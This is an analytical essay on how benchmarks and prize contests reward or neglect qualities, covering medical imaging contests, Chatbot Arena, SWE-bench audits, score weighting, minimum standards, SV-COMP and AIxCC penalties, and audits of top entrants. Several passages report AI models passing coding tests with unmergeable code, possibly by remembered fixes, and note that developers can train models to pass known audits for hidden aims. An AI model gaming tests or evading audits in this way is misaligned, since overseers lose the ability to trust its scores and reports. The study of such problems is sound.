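Even without systematic overfitting, chance can decide who comes first. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, examined eight Kaggle contests on medical images. They compared the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top tenth with the typical shift in scores between the public and final test data. In most of the eight, the lead was smaller than the shift, so a new set of patients could have reversed it.

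The winner can also depend on what the sponsor chooses to measure. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein et al., 2018) found that rankings were often sensitive to the metric, the method of combining results and the expert who drew the reference outlines. Suppose a contest asks for the outline of a tumour. A score based on overlap rewards a program for covering most of the right area and barely penalizes a thin spur running into healthy tissue, while a score based on the largest distance between the program's outline and the reference outline penalizes the spur heavily. A surgeon may care about the spur, while a doctor tracking the tumour's volume may not. *Metrics Reloaded* (2024), later guidelines from many of the same researchers, advises organizers to start from the clinical purpose when they choose a metric.

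If all the test images come from one scanner, even a better metric can't measure how well a program works on another. The liver-outlining programs mentioned earlier differed most on images from unfamiliar scanners, and neither an overlap metric nor a distance metric would have revealed this on images from familiar ones.

### Rankings by vote

Chatbot Arena's scores can miss aspects of quality even though voters may consider anything they like about an answer, because voters can only reward what they notice. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, found that judges rated answers containing factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In 2024, Arena's operators estimated how much presentation affected votes on their site. Length had the strongest influence of the features they examined, and several models changed rank once they adjusted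 for style.

Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, which took second place in April 2025. Arena then tested the version that Meta had released to the public, and it came 32nd. Picking the luckiest of 27 private variants can reorder closely ranked models, but it would hardly account for a difference of 30 places, so tuning for voters' tastes probably explains most of it. The public could learn little from the high rank about the version they could download, although the two results do not show which version was more accurate.

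### Code that passes its tests

Most coding benchmarks use automated tests instead of human judgement. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model tested on SWE-bench Verified receives an open-source project's code as it stood before a particular repair, along with a description of the problem users had reported. The model writes a change to the code, and two sets of tests check that the change solves the problem and leaves everything else working. The people who maintain such a project also care whether the new code is clear, concise and consistent with the rest, because they will have to read and modify it for years.

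METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the difference. METR, which evaluates AI systems, hired four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know where each change came from. They also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs, which the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to adjust for the reviewers' strictness.

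The models' code passed the tests on about 56 per cent of tasks, but the adjusted share that maintainers would have accepted into the project was 24 percentage points lower. Roughly half of the passing changes were not good enough to accept. Some broke other parts of the project or failed to solve the problem properly, faults that better tests might have caught, while others worked but were badly written.

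The test scores also did not reflect differences in code quality between developers' models. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks, respectively, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially worse than the Claude models' code.

The review was lenient in some ways. Maintainers normally expect a change to include tests, but METR told them to ignore this requirement. The tasks were also small, with original repairs averaging about 17 lines. In an earlier METR study of 18 tasks, where repairs averaged over 500 lines, the AI's code also often worked but was not ready to use.

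The review put the models at a disadvantage by giving each one a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments from a maintainer. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults and does not see the faults as a basic limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

### When the test is wrong

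Flaws in a benchmark can also make its scores a poor measure of usefulness. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a task in the original SWE-bench that required the program to display a warning the problem description never mentioned. To pass the test, the warning had to match the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI hired software developers to screen out such tasks, which produced SWE-bench Verified.

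Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks left after the screening were flawed. METR's maintainers looked at 27 problems on which models had failed the tests and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution. But in February 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

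OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and later withdrew that recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An audit then found that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. An automated review flagged 27.4 per cent, and a panel of software engineers flagged 34.1 per cent.

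Some tests check too little, which inflates the score because incomplete repairs pass. A developer who trains a model on such tests also rewards it for incomplete work. The engineers considered inadequate checking the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. In most of the other broken tasks, the tests demanded details that the instructions left out or contradicted, so good work could fail and lower the score.

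The audit also casts doubt on the highest scores. By the engineers' count, about 25 per cent of tasks had faults other than tests that checked too little. If nobody could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 75 per cent, but the best models reached 80. Either the engineers called too many tasks broken, or models passed at least 5 per cent of the tasks by guessing details they had not been given or by remembering the original fix.

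### Neglect or ordinary difficulty

Maintainable code is hard to write, with or without a benchmark. The reviewers rejected almost a third of the human repairs, which were written by people with no stake in SWE-bench. A model whose developer had never heard of the benchmark might have failed the same reviews just as often, but there is no such model to compare. The medical imaging contests also lack such a comparison.

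A trend over time would be better evidence than a gap at one moment. If developers have been moving effort from code quality to test scores, scores should rise faster than maintainers' approval. METR found that approval rose more slowly than scores, with a difference of 9.6 percentage points a year and a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, approval rose faster than scores. Even a clear trend would be ambiguous, because quality may be harder to improve than correctness. METR's breakdown of the failures is some evidence against simple neglect, since the main change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better code quality, which the tests did not reward.

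Entrants' own accounts can supply some of what the results leave out. Koren recalls that when the Netflix Prize entered its last 30 days, his team concluded that even a new and accurate way of predicting ratings was unlikely to change its score. The team worked on better blending instead, because it offered a safer return in the time left. The contest plainly directed the team's work here, but the shift was from one way of raising the score to another, much like the shift between creative and mechanistic work in Qiu and colleagues' model. Koren's account is little evidence of whether the team would otherwise have spent the month making its program simpler or easier to run.

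## Weighted scores, separate prizes and minimum standards

The obvious remedy is for the hospital to test programs on the second scanner too. If a neighbour that owns the same machine lends it enough scans, the hospital will have two results for every program and will need a rule for awarding prizes. It could use a composite score, which is a weighted sum of the two results. It could offer a separate prize for each scanner. Or it could set a threshold gate, a minimum accuracy on the second scanner that a program must reach before its accuracy on the first counts. Teams will divide their effort differently under each rule, and the choice depends a good deal on how noisy the second test is.

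### How much weight a noisy test deserves

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to find the best weights for a benchmark. A designer publishes a score, and an AI laboratory decides how much to spend on raising it. With a single measure, the derivation takes a few lines. Let v be the weight on the measure, w the value of a point to society and s the variance of the noise. Let x be the measure's improvability, the number of points the laboratory adds for each unit of weight. The laboratory spends until another point costs it v, so it adds xv points at a cost of ½xv². A larger weight also magnifies the effect of luck on its reward, and this costs a laboratory with risk aversion r another ½rsv². The net benefit to everyone is

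wxv − ½xv² − ½rsv²

which is largest when

v* = xw / (x + rs)

If x, w and r are all 1, a measure with a noise variance of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a variance of 4 gets 0.2. A safety test could easily be the noisier one, because serious failures are rare and a short test may catch several or none. It would then count a quarter as much as an equally valuable but precise test of accuracy. The remedy is a more precise safety test. If the noise comes only from the limited number of test cases, using 16 times as many would cut the variance from 4 to 0.25 and raise the weight to 0.8.

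For several measures, Haupt and colleagues derive the rule

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

where v* and w are now lists of weights and values, and Σ is a table of the noise variances and covariances. M is the table version of x. It records how much a reward for each measure raises that measure, and how much it raises or lowers the others.

In the two-effort illustration, M is such that a unit of reward for work on one scanner raises that work by 4/3 and lowers work on the other by 2/3. Suppose both kinds of work are worth 1, r is 1, and the noise variance is 0.25 for the first scanner and 4 for the second. The best weights are then 0.5 and 0.19. With these weights, the team does 1.21 units of work on the first scanner and 0.58 on the second, which is less than the 0.67 it would do without any reward. Even an ideally weighted score can therefore leave a noisily measured quality more neglected than it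 would be with no score. If the two kinds of work helped each other instead, the first scanner's more precise test would get a weight of 1.17, more than the 1 that work on that scanner is worth, because rewarding it would also improve performance on the second scanner.

The rule changes when laboratories compete for a prize. For two equal laboratories, Haupt and colleagues find a formula of the same shape, but with r replaced by a number that depends on the prize. If the prize is large enough relative to the noise, this number becomes negative and a noisy measure gets extra weight. This is because a very large prize makes both laboratories work harder than the result is worth, since society uses only the winner's model, and noise weakens that incentive. In the illustration, where the first test has a standard deviation of 1.13 and the second has four times that, the change comes at a prize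 spread of about 8.3. A heavy weight on a noisy safety test might thus be justified when first place on a leaderboard is extremely valuable, but only as a way to reduce effort across the whole contest.

### An audit of benchmark questions

Most benchmarks weight every question equally despite these considerations. Haupt and colleagues studied the effect of equal weighting in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests for language models, by estimating the value, improvability and noise of individual questions.

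They based value on a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with, and used a language model to link each test question to kinds of work. Only 6 per cent of the links, weighted by relevance, were to activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance. In a sample of 317 questions, each of the 52 mathematics questions ranked below at least one general-knowledge question on workers' preferences.

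To measure improvability, they compared models with 4 billion parameters that had received different amounts of each kind of training. Fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve scores on half of the questions, reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35 per cent, and additional pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, was cheapest for 14 per cent. Scores on questions in the pretraining group cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those in the fine-tuning group. Weighting all questions equally therefore gives developers an incentive to spend their money on the ones that fine-tuning can improve.

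The noise estimates come from eight copies of a smaller model, each trained from a different random starting point. In HellaSwag, a model picks the right continuation of a passage from deliberately tempting options. After adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as MMLU, a set of exam-style questions.

The audit gives better evidence that questions differ than of how to weight them. Haupt and colleagues did not calculate v* for OLMES, which would have required choosing a value for r. Their measure of value leaves out consumers, scientific users and safety, and their models are far smaller than the leading ones. Rankings of single questions are also very uncertain. One HellaSwag question ranked 1,489th of some 14,900 for ease of improvement, with a 95 per cent interval from 194th to 13,373rd. Differences between groups of questions are more credible.

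### One prize or one for each quality

The hospital could offer $50,000 for the best program on each scanner instead of adding the results. Franckx and colleagues considered only a single prize for the weighted total. *Why pay for jobs (and not for tasks)?* (Czerny, Fosgerau and colleagues, 2019) compares the two arrangements for a fixed budget and two equally able entrants.

Splitting the money halves what an entrant can win on either task, which weakens the incentive. But adding two results also adds their noise, which weakens the incentive in a combined contest. If the noise is normal, independent and equal on both tasks, the sum of the two results has a standard deviation √2 times as large as each. A single prize W then gives each task a reward of

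0.282 W / (√2 σ)

while two prizes of W/2 give each task

0.282 W / (2σ)

The reward under the single prize is √2 times as large, so separate prizes need a 41 per cent bigger budget to produce the same effort. *Reward (only) the superprofessor* (Czerny and Jost, 2014), an early version of the paper, shows that the factor grows to √n for n tasks. The published paper concludes that the dilution of the prize generally outweighs the added noise. In the illustration, with a prize spread of 4 and noise of 1.13 in each test, a combined prize produces 1.14 units of work on each scanner, while two separate prizes of 2 produce 1.00.

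The early version also identifies situations that favour separate prizes. One is unequal noise, because the sponsor can put more of the money where effort responds to it most. This advantage exists only if the combined contest simply adds the results. A sponsor who can also choose the weights does at least as well with one prize. To give the tasks rewards of α₁ and α₂, separate prizes cost

3.54 (σ₁α₁ + σ₂α₂)

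and a single prize costs

3.54 √(σ₁²α₁² + σ₂²α₂²)

which is never more.

Unequal ability is a better reason to split the prize. If one team has the same head start on both scanners, adding the results doubles its lead but increases the noise by a factor of only √2. This makes the combined contest more one-sided, so both teams have less reason to try. With equal normal noise, separate prizes give the stronger incentive once the head start on each scanner exceeds about 1.2 standard deviations.

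Teams may also have different strengths. *Contest in Multitasking* argues that a new ranking attracts entrants who had little chance in the old one, and that the added competition can raise effort in both. Some Chinese provinces have introduced separate rankings for assessing county officials. Anhui, for example, began to distinguish strong manufacturing counties from strong ecological ones in 2018. The paper's evidence that separate rankings raised effort is weak, because the reforms it studies also changed the indicators and their weights.

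Czerny and colleagues study how hard entrants work, while Hu and Wang (2021), in *Joint vs. Separate Crowdsourcing Contests*, study the quality of the product the sponsor ends up with. Separate contests let the sponsor combine the best solution for one attribute with the best for another, even if different entrants supplied them. Hu and Wang find that separate contests are better when luck strongly affects performance or there are many entrants, and that a joint contest is better when luck matters little or there are few entrants.

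A rough calculation with the two-effort illustration gives the same pattern. Suppose that luck affects the real quality of the work, as it does when a research idea happens to succeed, and not just the test result. With k equally able teams, the extra quality from choosing the best of each kind outweighs the loss of effort when

σ² > 0.47 W / k

For a prize spread of 4, separate prizes win if σ is above 0.97 with two teams, or above 0.43 with ten.

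The hospital cannot use this advantage because it needs both qualities in the same program. Netflix could combine the work of different teams by adding up their predictions, but the number of parts then became a problem.

A sponsor can also award one prize by counting how many tests each entrant wins. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies this rule for two entrants with different costs of effort. If luck matters enough for a stable outcome to exist, the sponsor gets the most effort by giving the whole prize to an entrant who wins by a sufficient margin and otherwise splitting it equally. The weaker entrant can then gain half the prize by losing only narrowly. Counting wins also stops a huge lead on one test from making up for losses on several others. A program could still win the contest while coming last on safety, which a sponsor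 may not accept.

### Minimum standards

A gate rules this out. Suppose the hospital requires the equivalent of 1 unit of work on the second scanner and then ranks the qualifying programs by accuracy on the first. If the second test has no noise, each team does exactly the 1 unit required. Its reward for work on the first scanner is still 1, so it expands that work until

e₁ + ½ − 1 = 1

which gives 1.5 units. The table compares this with the other rules, for two teams, a prize spread of 4 and noise of 1.13 in the first test. The total is the value of one team's work to the hospital if a unit of either kind is worth 1.

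| Rule | Work on first scanner | Work on second scanner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner only | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Two prizes of 2, equal noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Equal weights, equal noise | 1.14 | 1.14 | 2.28 |
| Equal weights, second test four times as noisy | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.66 |
| Gate at 1, no noise in second test | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Gate at 1, equal noise | 0.70 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
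| Gate at 1, second test four times as noisy | 0.81 | 0.86 | 1.67 |

Equal weights do badly when the second test is very noisy, because its noise enters the total score and weakens the reward for work on either scanner. With this prize, the hospital would get the most total work by giving the second test one-sixteenth of the weight of the first. But the teams would then do 1.92 units of work on the first scanner and only 0.10 on the second, which is close to what they would do if there were no second test.

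A noiseless gate does better than equal weights partly because the second test never enters the ranking. With the bar at 1.33, the teams would do 1.33 units of each kind of work, which is what the hospital would choose if it also counted the burden on the teams. Equal weights achieve this only with the larger prize spread of 5.7 calculated earlier. The comparison slightly favors the gate because it assumes a perfect test. To use a gate, the hospital must also know where to set the bar, whereas with weights it needs to know only what each quality is worth.

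Where the minimum standard is set matters because teams have no reason to exceed it. With the minimum at 1, a little more work on the second scanner would be worth 1 per unit to the hospital and cost a team 0.75, but it would earn the team nothing. Entries therefore cluster at the minimum. This does little harm if the quality matters mainly up to some level, like a car's ability to stop within a certain distance. But if every further improvement saves lives, it is a poor result, and the sponsor should also give the quality some weight above the minimum.

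Noise in the gate test stops teams from bunching at the bar. A program exactly at the bar would fail half the time, so teams aim higher. If the second test is as noisy as the first and the hospital pays nobody when both teams fail, each team does 1.50 units of work on the second scanner but only 0.70 on the first, because accuracy on the first decides the prize only if both programs pass. Each program still fails about a third of the time, and nobody wins in about one contest in nine. When the second test is four times as noisy, the gate does no better than equal weights, because passing depends mostly on luck.

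A bar can also be too high. With a prize spread of 4 and no noise in the gate test, both teams would meet a bar of 2.5. Only one would meet a bar of 3, because the effort is worthwhile only for a team that is likely to win. With no rival, that team takes the prize without doing any work on the first scanner. If the bar is 4, neither team tries to meet it.

Minimum standards also tempt people to misreport their results, as students given a target did in Cadsby and colleagues' word-puzzle study. A sponsor should therefore run the qualifying test itself.

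### Gates in the Automotive X Prize

The Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, which paid out $10 million in 2010, relied almost entirely on minimum standards. Diamandis (2010) lists them in *Remarks before the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming*. A car had to achieve at least 100 MPGe (100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol) and emit less than 200 grams of carbon dioxide per mile. It also had to meet key federal safety standards and be suitable for production at 10,000 a year and at a plausible price. Cars in the mainstream class had to carry four people and travel 200 miles without refuelling, while those in the alternative class had to carry two people and travel 100 miles.

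Illuminati Motor Works' *X Prize Competition Tests*, an entrant's copy of the rules for the final stage, lists further minimums. For instance, a car had to stop from 60 miles an hour within 170 feet and change lanes twice at 45 miles an hour without hitting a cone. If more than one car in a class passed every test, the fastest over 100 miles won, provided it still achieved 100 MPGe. An entrant therefore gained nothing directly by exceeding the minimum fuel economy, even though fuel economy was the purpose of the prize.

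The contest attracted 136 vehicle designs, of which nine reached the final and three won. The winner of the $5 million mainstream prize, Edison2's Very Light Car, achieved 102.5 MPGe according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Three teams awarded share of 10 million purse* (2010). That looks like bunching, and Diamandis reports teams saying that they had not designed for the best possible fuel economy. They had aimed for the car most suitable for mass production that still met the target. For a sponsor who wanted cars that people could buy, the gate did its job. (XPRIZE now credits the car with 113 miles per gallon on its ethanol fuel, which would put it further above the bar.)

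Edison2 was also the only mainstream team to reach the final round, as Scientific American's *3 next-gen vehicles take the $10-million Automotive X PRIZE* notes. Like the single team that meets a bar of 3 in the illustration, it had no rival left, so it could win just by passing the remaining tests.

The winners of the alternative class did not bunch near the fuel economy target. One of them reached 205.3 MPGe, and Li-ion Motors' electric Wave II reached 187, according to Xconomy's *We Can Get There From Here* (2010). The target seems to have barely constrained such cars. Range is usually harder for a battery car, and Xconomy gives the Wave II's range only as over 100 miles, where the minimum was 100. This may be bunching too, or the testers may have had no reason to measure further. Three winners are too few to show a pattern, and a fair test would need the results of the cars that failed.

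There is some direct evidence that a minimum standard led a team to work on safety. Ron Cerven, who led the Li-ion team, said the prize had sped up the team's development of safety systems, and gave the example of the rule that a car's electrical system must shut down after an accident. His remark comes from the organizer's own testimony, but a ranking by fuel economy alone would not have rewarded this work.

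The mass-production requirement was a much weaker minimum standard. Testers could measure braking distance on the track, but they had to judge from designs and business plans whether a company could build 10,000 cars a year.

### Penalties for wrong answers

A penalty falls between a weight and a minimum standard. SV-COMP is an annual competition for software that checks whether other programs satisfy a specification, such as never reading memory they shouldn't. *Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024) gives the scoring, which has not changed since 2021. A tool earns 2 points for correctly reporting that a program meets its specification and 1 for correctly reporting a violation. It loses 32 points for passing a faulty program and 16 for a false alarm, and it scores zero for answering "unknown".

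These numbers determine how sure a tool should be before it answers. If it has a probability p of being right that a program is correct, answering pays on average only when

2p − 32(1 − p) > 0

so p must exceed 32/34, or 94 per cent. The threshold for reporting a violation is the same. Even a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time earns an average of only 0.3 points for each program it declares correct, compared with 2 for one that never errs. The competition adds a gate for each answer. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* requires a witness, a machine-readable account of why the answer is right, and Beyer's table awards points only if a separate program confirms the result from it.

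The competition also publishes separate rankings for finding violations and for proving programs correct. In SV-COMP's 2026 results for the C programming language, UAutomizer won the overall and proof rankings, while Symbiotic won the ranking for finding violations. Goblint and Mopsa came second and third for proofs but did not reach the overall top three. The separate rankings thus recognize specialized tools that a single total would have hidden. It is harder to tell how much the penalties have contributed to the tools' caution, because the competition has not tried milder ones in recent years.

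The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the US defence research agency DARPA, combined all of these methods. In its final in August 2025, systems built by seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and repairing security flaws in open-source software without human help. AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines the score for each challenge as

A × (discovery + repair + assessment + bundles)

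A system earned up to 2 points for an input that proved a flaw by making the program crash, and up to 6 for a patch that repaired one. It could earn 1 point for judging whether a warning about the code was correct, and up to 7 for a bundle, which linked the findings about the same flaw. A wrong bundle lost as many points as a right one would have gained. Points for crashing inputs, patches and judgements fell gradually to half by the deadline. A bundle that included a warning lost less of its value over time, because the points for linking the warning stayed fixed. DARPA weighted repair heavily because it saw plenty of existing work on finding flaws automatically and a gap in fixing them.

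Patches also had to pass all of the software's functionality tests, and a patch that failed any of them scored zero, however well it repaired the flaw. Without this rule, a system could have earned points for repairing a flaw in a way that made the program useless.

The multiplier A penalized inaccuracy through

A = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. The formula is very lenient. A system that was wrong half the time lost 6 per cent of its points. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that the organizers wanted to discourage spam without discouraging teams from trying new techniques.

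Suppose a system has promptly found, patched and bundled three flaws in one challenge and made one mistake. It has nine accurate submissions and 36 points before the multiplier. Another wrong patch would lower its score by about 0.04 points, while a correct one would add at least 3 points, even if submitted at the deadline. The table compares this with the other penalties.

| Submission | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Confidence needed |
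|---|---|---|---|
| SV-COMP: program is correct | 2 | 32 | 94% |
| SV-COMP: program has a violation | 1 | 16 | 94% |
| AIxCC: bundle of a crash and a patch | 4 | 4 | About 50% |
| AIxCC: one more patch at the deadline | 3 | 0.04 | About 1% |

Some entrants responded to this. CyberSecAI, a secondary summary of the contest, reports that the third-placed team's system could submit up to two speculative patches for each flaw it had proved. Zhang and colleagues describe another finalist, Lacrosse, which wrote patches for suspected flaws without first proving that the flaws existed. Such patches could not have scored in the semifinal a year earlier, when a patch counted only if the same system had proved the flaw. The organizers dropped this condition because it put systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws at a disadvantage. Every finalist also submitted its proofs as soon as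 it had them, as expected when points decline with time.

Team Atlanta won with 392.76 points, and 91 per cent of its submissions were accurate. AIxCC's scoreboard lists 393.18 points before the accuracy multiplier, so inaccuracy lowered its score by less than half a point. Patches earned 171 of its points, bundles 136 and discovery 80. Together the finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43, according to DARPA. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted. The contest produced systems that could repair software, but no second group competed under different weights, so there is no way to tell how many more patches the extra points for repair produced.

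The organizers considered special recognition for patches that barely slowed the software down and for systems that used their resources efficiently, but left both qualities out of the score and the standings. The guide also prohibits patches that hide a flaw instead of repairing it. In its example, a program crashes because it releases the same memory twice, and a system "fixes" it by deleting every instruction that releases memory. The crash would stop, and the program might pass its functionality tests while using more and more memory. Automatic scoring could miss such a patch, so the organizers reserved the right to audit submissions and disqualify a team.

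## Auditing the highest scorers

A minimum standard works only if the sponsor can test every entry, as the hospital can with borrowed scans. But to find out whether radiologists can rely on a program, the hospital might have to install it and watch them use it for a month. It could do that for the winner but not for a hundred teams. In a selective audit, the sponsor does this kind of expensive inspection only on the highest-scoring entries, and an entry that fails wins nothing.

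Sinclair-Desgagné's *How to Restore Higher-Powered Incentives in Multitask Agencies* (1999) developed the theory for an employer and an employee. It showed that strong rewards can work, despite Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak incentives, if the employer inspects the less visible work whenever the visible work goes well. An employee who passes the inspection earns more than one who is not inspected, and an employee who fails earns less. Working hard on the visible task makes an inspection more likely, which appeals only to an employee who has also taken care over the rest.

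### How the audit changes the reward

Suppose two equally able teams compete for a prize spread of 4, with noise of 1.13 in each score. The hospital audits the winner, whose program passes with probability e₂/2, where e₂ is the team's unscored effort. If the program fails, the hospital keeps the prize. A team can then expect to win

W × G(own e₁ − rival's e₁) × e₂/2

A unit of scored effort improves the chance of finishing first as much as before, but first place pays only if the program passes. The reward for scored effort is therefore

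W × g(0) × e₂/2 = e₂/2

A unit of unscored effort raises the chance of passing by ½. This matters only if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the reward for unscored effort is 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. In the two-effort illustration, each team expands its efforts until

e₁ + ½e₂ − 1 = e₂/2

e₂ + ½e₁ − 1 = 1

which gives 1 unit of scored effort and 1.5 units of unscored effort, compared with 2 and 0 without the audit. The program passes three times out of four, so a unit of scored effort earns 0.75 instead of 1. If the hospital values both kinds of effort at 1, it gets a total of 2.5 from each team. This equals the total from a noiseless minimum standard of 1, but the hospital inspects only one program.

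The table shows what happens when the prize changes.

| Prize spread | Scored effort, no audit | Unscored effort, no audit | Scored effort, audit | Unscored effort, audit | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 1.14 | 57% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 75% |
| 6 | 2.50 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.78 | 89% |

With an audit, a bigger prize increases both kinds of effort. Sinclair-Desgagné describes the efforts as becoming complements, but in this example more of one makes the other more attractive only when the prize spread is above 4. Each extra unit of unscored effort raises the reward for scored effort by W × g(0)/2 and its marginal cost by ½, and these increases are equal at a spread of 4.

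### When to inspect the best and not the worst

Sinclair-Desgagné proves that auditing high performers is the employer's best policy if two conditions hold. The first is that each result depends only on the effort put into its own task and on independent luck. The second is that the employee's absolute prudence, which measures how much more willing they are to face a gamble when they are well off, is more than three times their absolute risk aversion. Risk matters because an inspection is a gamble, and employees who disliked it enough would avoid doing well on the visible task.

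Sinclair-Desgagné (2001), in *Incentives in Common Agency*, shows that this condition is restrictive. If the value of an income z is z^(1−ω), risk aversion is ω/z and prudence is (1 + ω)/z, so prudence exceeds three times risk aversion only when ω is below ½. At ω = ½, a person with no other wealth would accept $25,000 in place of a 50% chance of $100,000. The condition always fails under constant absolute risk aversion, which Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed. Fagart and Sinclair-Desgagné (2002), in *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis*, find that when prudence is less than three times risk aversion, the employer should inspect poor performers instead, using the audit as a threat.

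A contest sponsor has a simpler reason to audit the highest scorers first. Losers receive nothing, so failing an audit would take nothing from them. *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* (2007), a paper about cheating, likewise finds that monitoring the winner more than the loser reduces the cost of enforcement, and that less monitoring is needed if a cheat's prize goes to someone else. Bias Variance Labs has such a rule in its contest, where the next-highest scorer replaces a potential winner who is disqualified.

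Suppose the hospital gives the prize to the runner-up if the winner fails the audit and the runner-up's program passes. Scored effort falls slightly, to 0.88, because second place is no longer worthless, while unscored effort rises to 1.71. The prize goes unpaid only about 2 per cent of the time. This rule also removes a conflict of interest, since a hospital that keeps forfeited prizes saves money whenever it fails a winner.

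A large field weakens the audit. With ten equally able teams and the original rule, each team has only a one in ten chance of being inspected. Unscored effort is 0.79, up from 0.30 without an audit, but the winner fails the inspection 60 per cent of the time. In a real contest, the audit would affect the teams most likely to win more than the rest.

Direct evidence on such schemes is scarce. Sinclair-Desgagné mentions promising early results from a trial of such inspections for industrial safety in Delaware and Pennsylvania, but the firms there were not competing for a prize.

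### What contest organizers check

Contest organizers already single out leading entries for inspection. According to a Kaggle handbook from Packt, the final ranking stays unofficial until Kaggle's staff have checked that contestants followed the rules, and disqualifications sometimes change the order. Under Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines*, entrants in the top ten have 48 hours to hand over their code, and the top three in a contest with prizes must submit it for verification. Zindi's *How to Ensure a Successful Code Review* (2024) warns that if the code does not reproduce an entrant's score, Zindi may rank the entrant by the score the code does produce. The *Rules* of LNQ2023, a medical imaging contest, require a technical report, code and a runnable program from the top five in each track.

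These checks are selective, as they should be under the theory, but they mostly test whether the score is genuine. An honest team will pass whether or not its program works on a second scanner. If q is its chance of passing, the reward for scored effort is W × g(0) × q and the reward for unscored effort is zero. With q close to 1, the teams go back to 2 units of scored effort and none of unscored effort, so auditing for cheating does almost nothing to reduce neglect.

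It may not catch the cheating either. In April 2019 PetFinder.my (2019), a Malaysian pet adoption site, congratulated the winners of its Kaggle contest to predict how quickly pets would find homes. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth while still at school, volunteered to help the company install the winning programs. Nine months after the contest closed, he discovered that the first-place team had obtained test answers and hidden them in its code, behind functions with ordinary names such as "process". To keep its score believable, the team had used only some of the answers. It scored 0.912 out of 1, and Minixhofer calculated that without the stolen answers it would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th. Kaggle disqualified the team.

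Rerunning the program on the same pets would have reproduced the 0.912, because the answers were in the code, but testing it on new pets would have exposed the fraud. Some organizers now use new data in their checks. Microblink's *FREUID Challenge*, held on Kaggle in 2026, required teams to freeze their programs before the organizers released a private set of images. The organizers then planned to run the programs themselves, without network access, and compare the results with what each team had submitted. In another contest, a host from DrivenData told entrants that the company would retrain the winning models on data that had not been anonymized and use the results for the final ranking.

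Testing entries on new data of the same kind doesn't show whether they are robust or easy to maintain. Contest organizers often deal with such qualities after awarding the prizes. In *Winning model documentation*, Barbadillo answers a standard questionnaire about which features mattered most and how long the work took. The answers help a sponsor understand the program, but the questionnaire sets no standard that the program must meet. For a contest on children's speech that closed in April 2026, DrivenData planned further work on the best entries to make them robust enough for wider use. Paying for robustness separately is sensible if someone can add it later, which would have been hard with the blend that won Netflix's contest.

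Sponsors can also ignore the ranking when they choose what to use. DrivenData's *Life beyond the leaderboard* reports that, after a contest on detecting spacecraft, NASA installed the second-placed program on a small satellite. Such a choice rewards quality only if entrants expect it and value having their program used.

### Preparing for the inspector

An audit can also miss some aspects of quality. If the hospital announces that it will test the winner on the second scanner, a team can adapt its program to that machine and ignore a third. In the illustration, e₂ then covers only the unscored work that the audit can detect, and other unscored work still earns nothing. Keeping the details secret makes it harder to prepare for the audit alone, but teams need to know roughly what the hospital wants before they can work on it. Audits of AI models for hidden aims have the same problem, since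 developers can train a model to pass a known test.

Lagziel and Lehrer (2018), in *The Rise of Manipulation in Stiff Competitions*, point out that entrants devise their manipulations after the sponsor has fixed the rules. In their model, entrants can take a gamble that might raise their score but leaves them a much smaller prize if they win. With enough rivals, everyone gambles. Weak entrants gamble because they have almost no chance otherwise and lose nothing by failing, and this pushes stronger entrants to gamble too. The result requires that a manipulator who wins still keeps something, so it applies when an audit often misses the manipulation but not when it reliably takes away the whole prize.

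In *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank‐Order Tournaments*, Stowe and Gilpatric (2010) find that the best entrant to audit also depends on the strength of enforcement. The entrant who is ahead has more reason to cheat when audits are rare, and the one who is behind has more reason when they are common.

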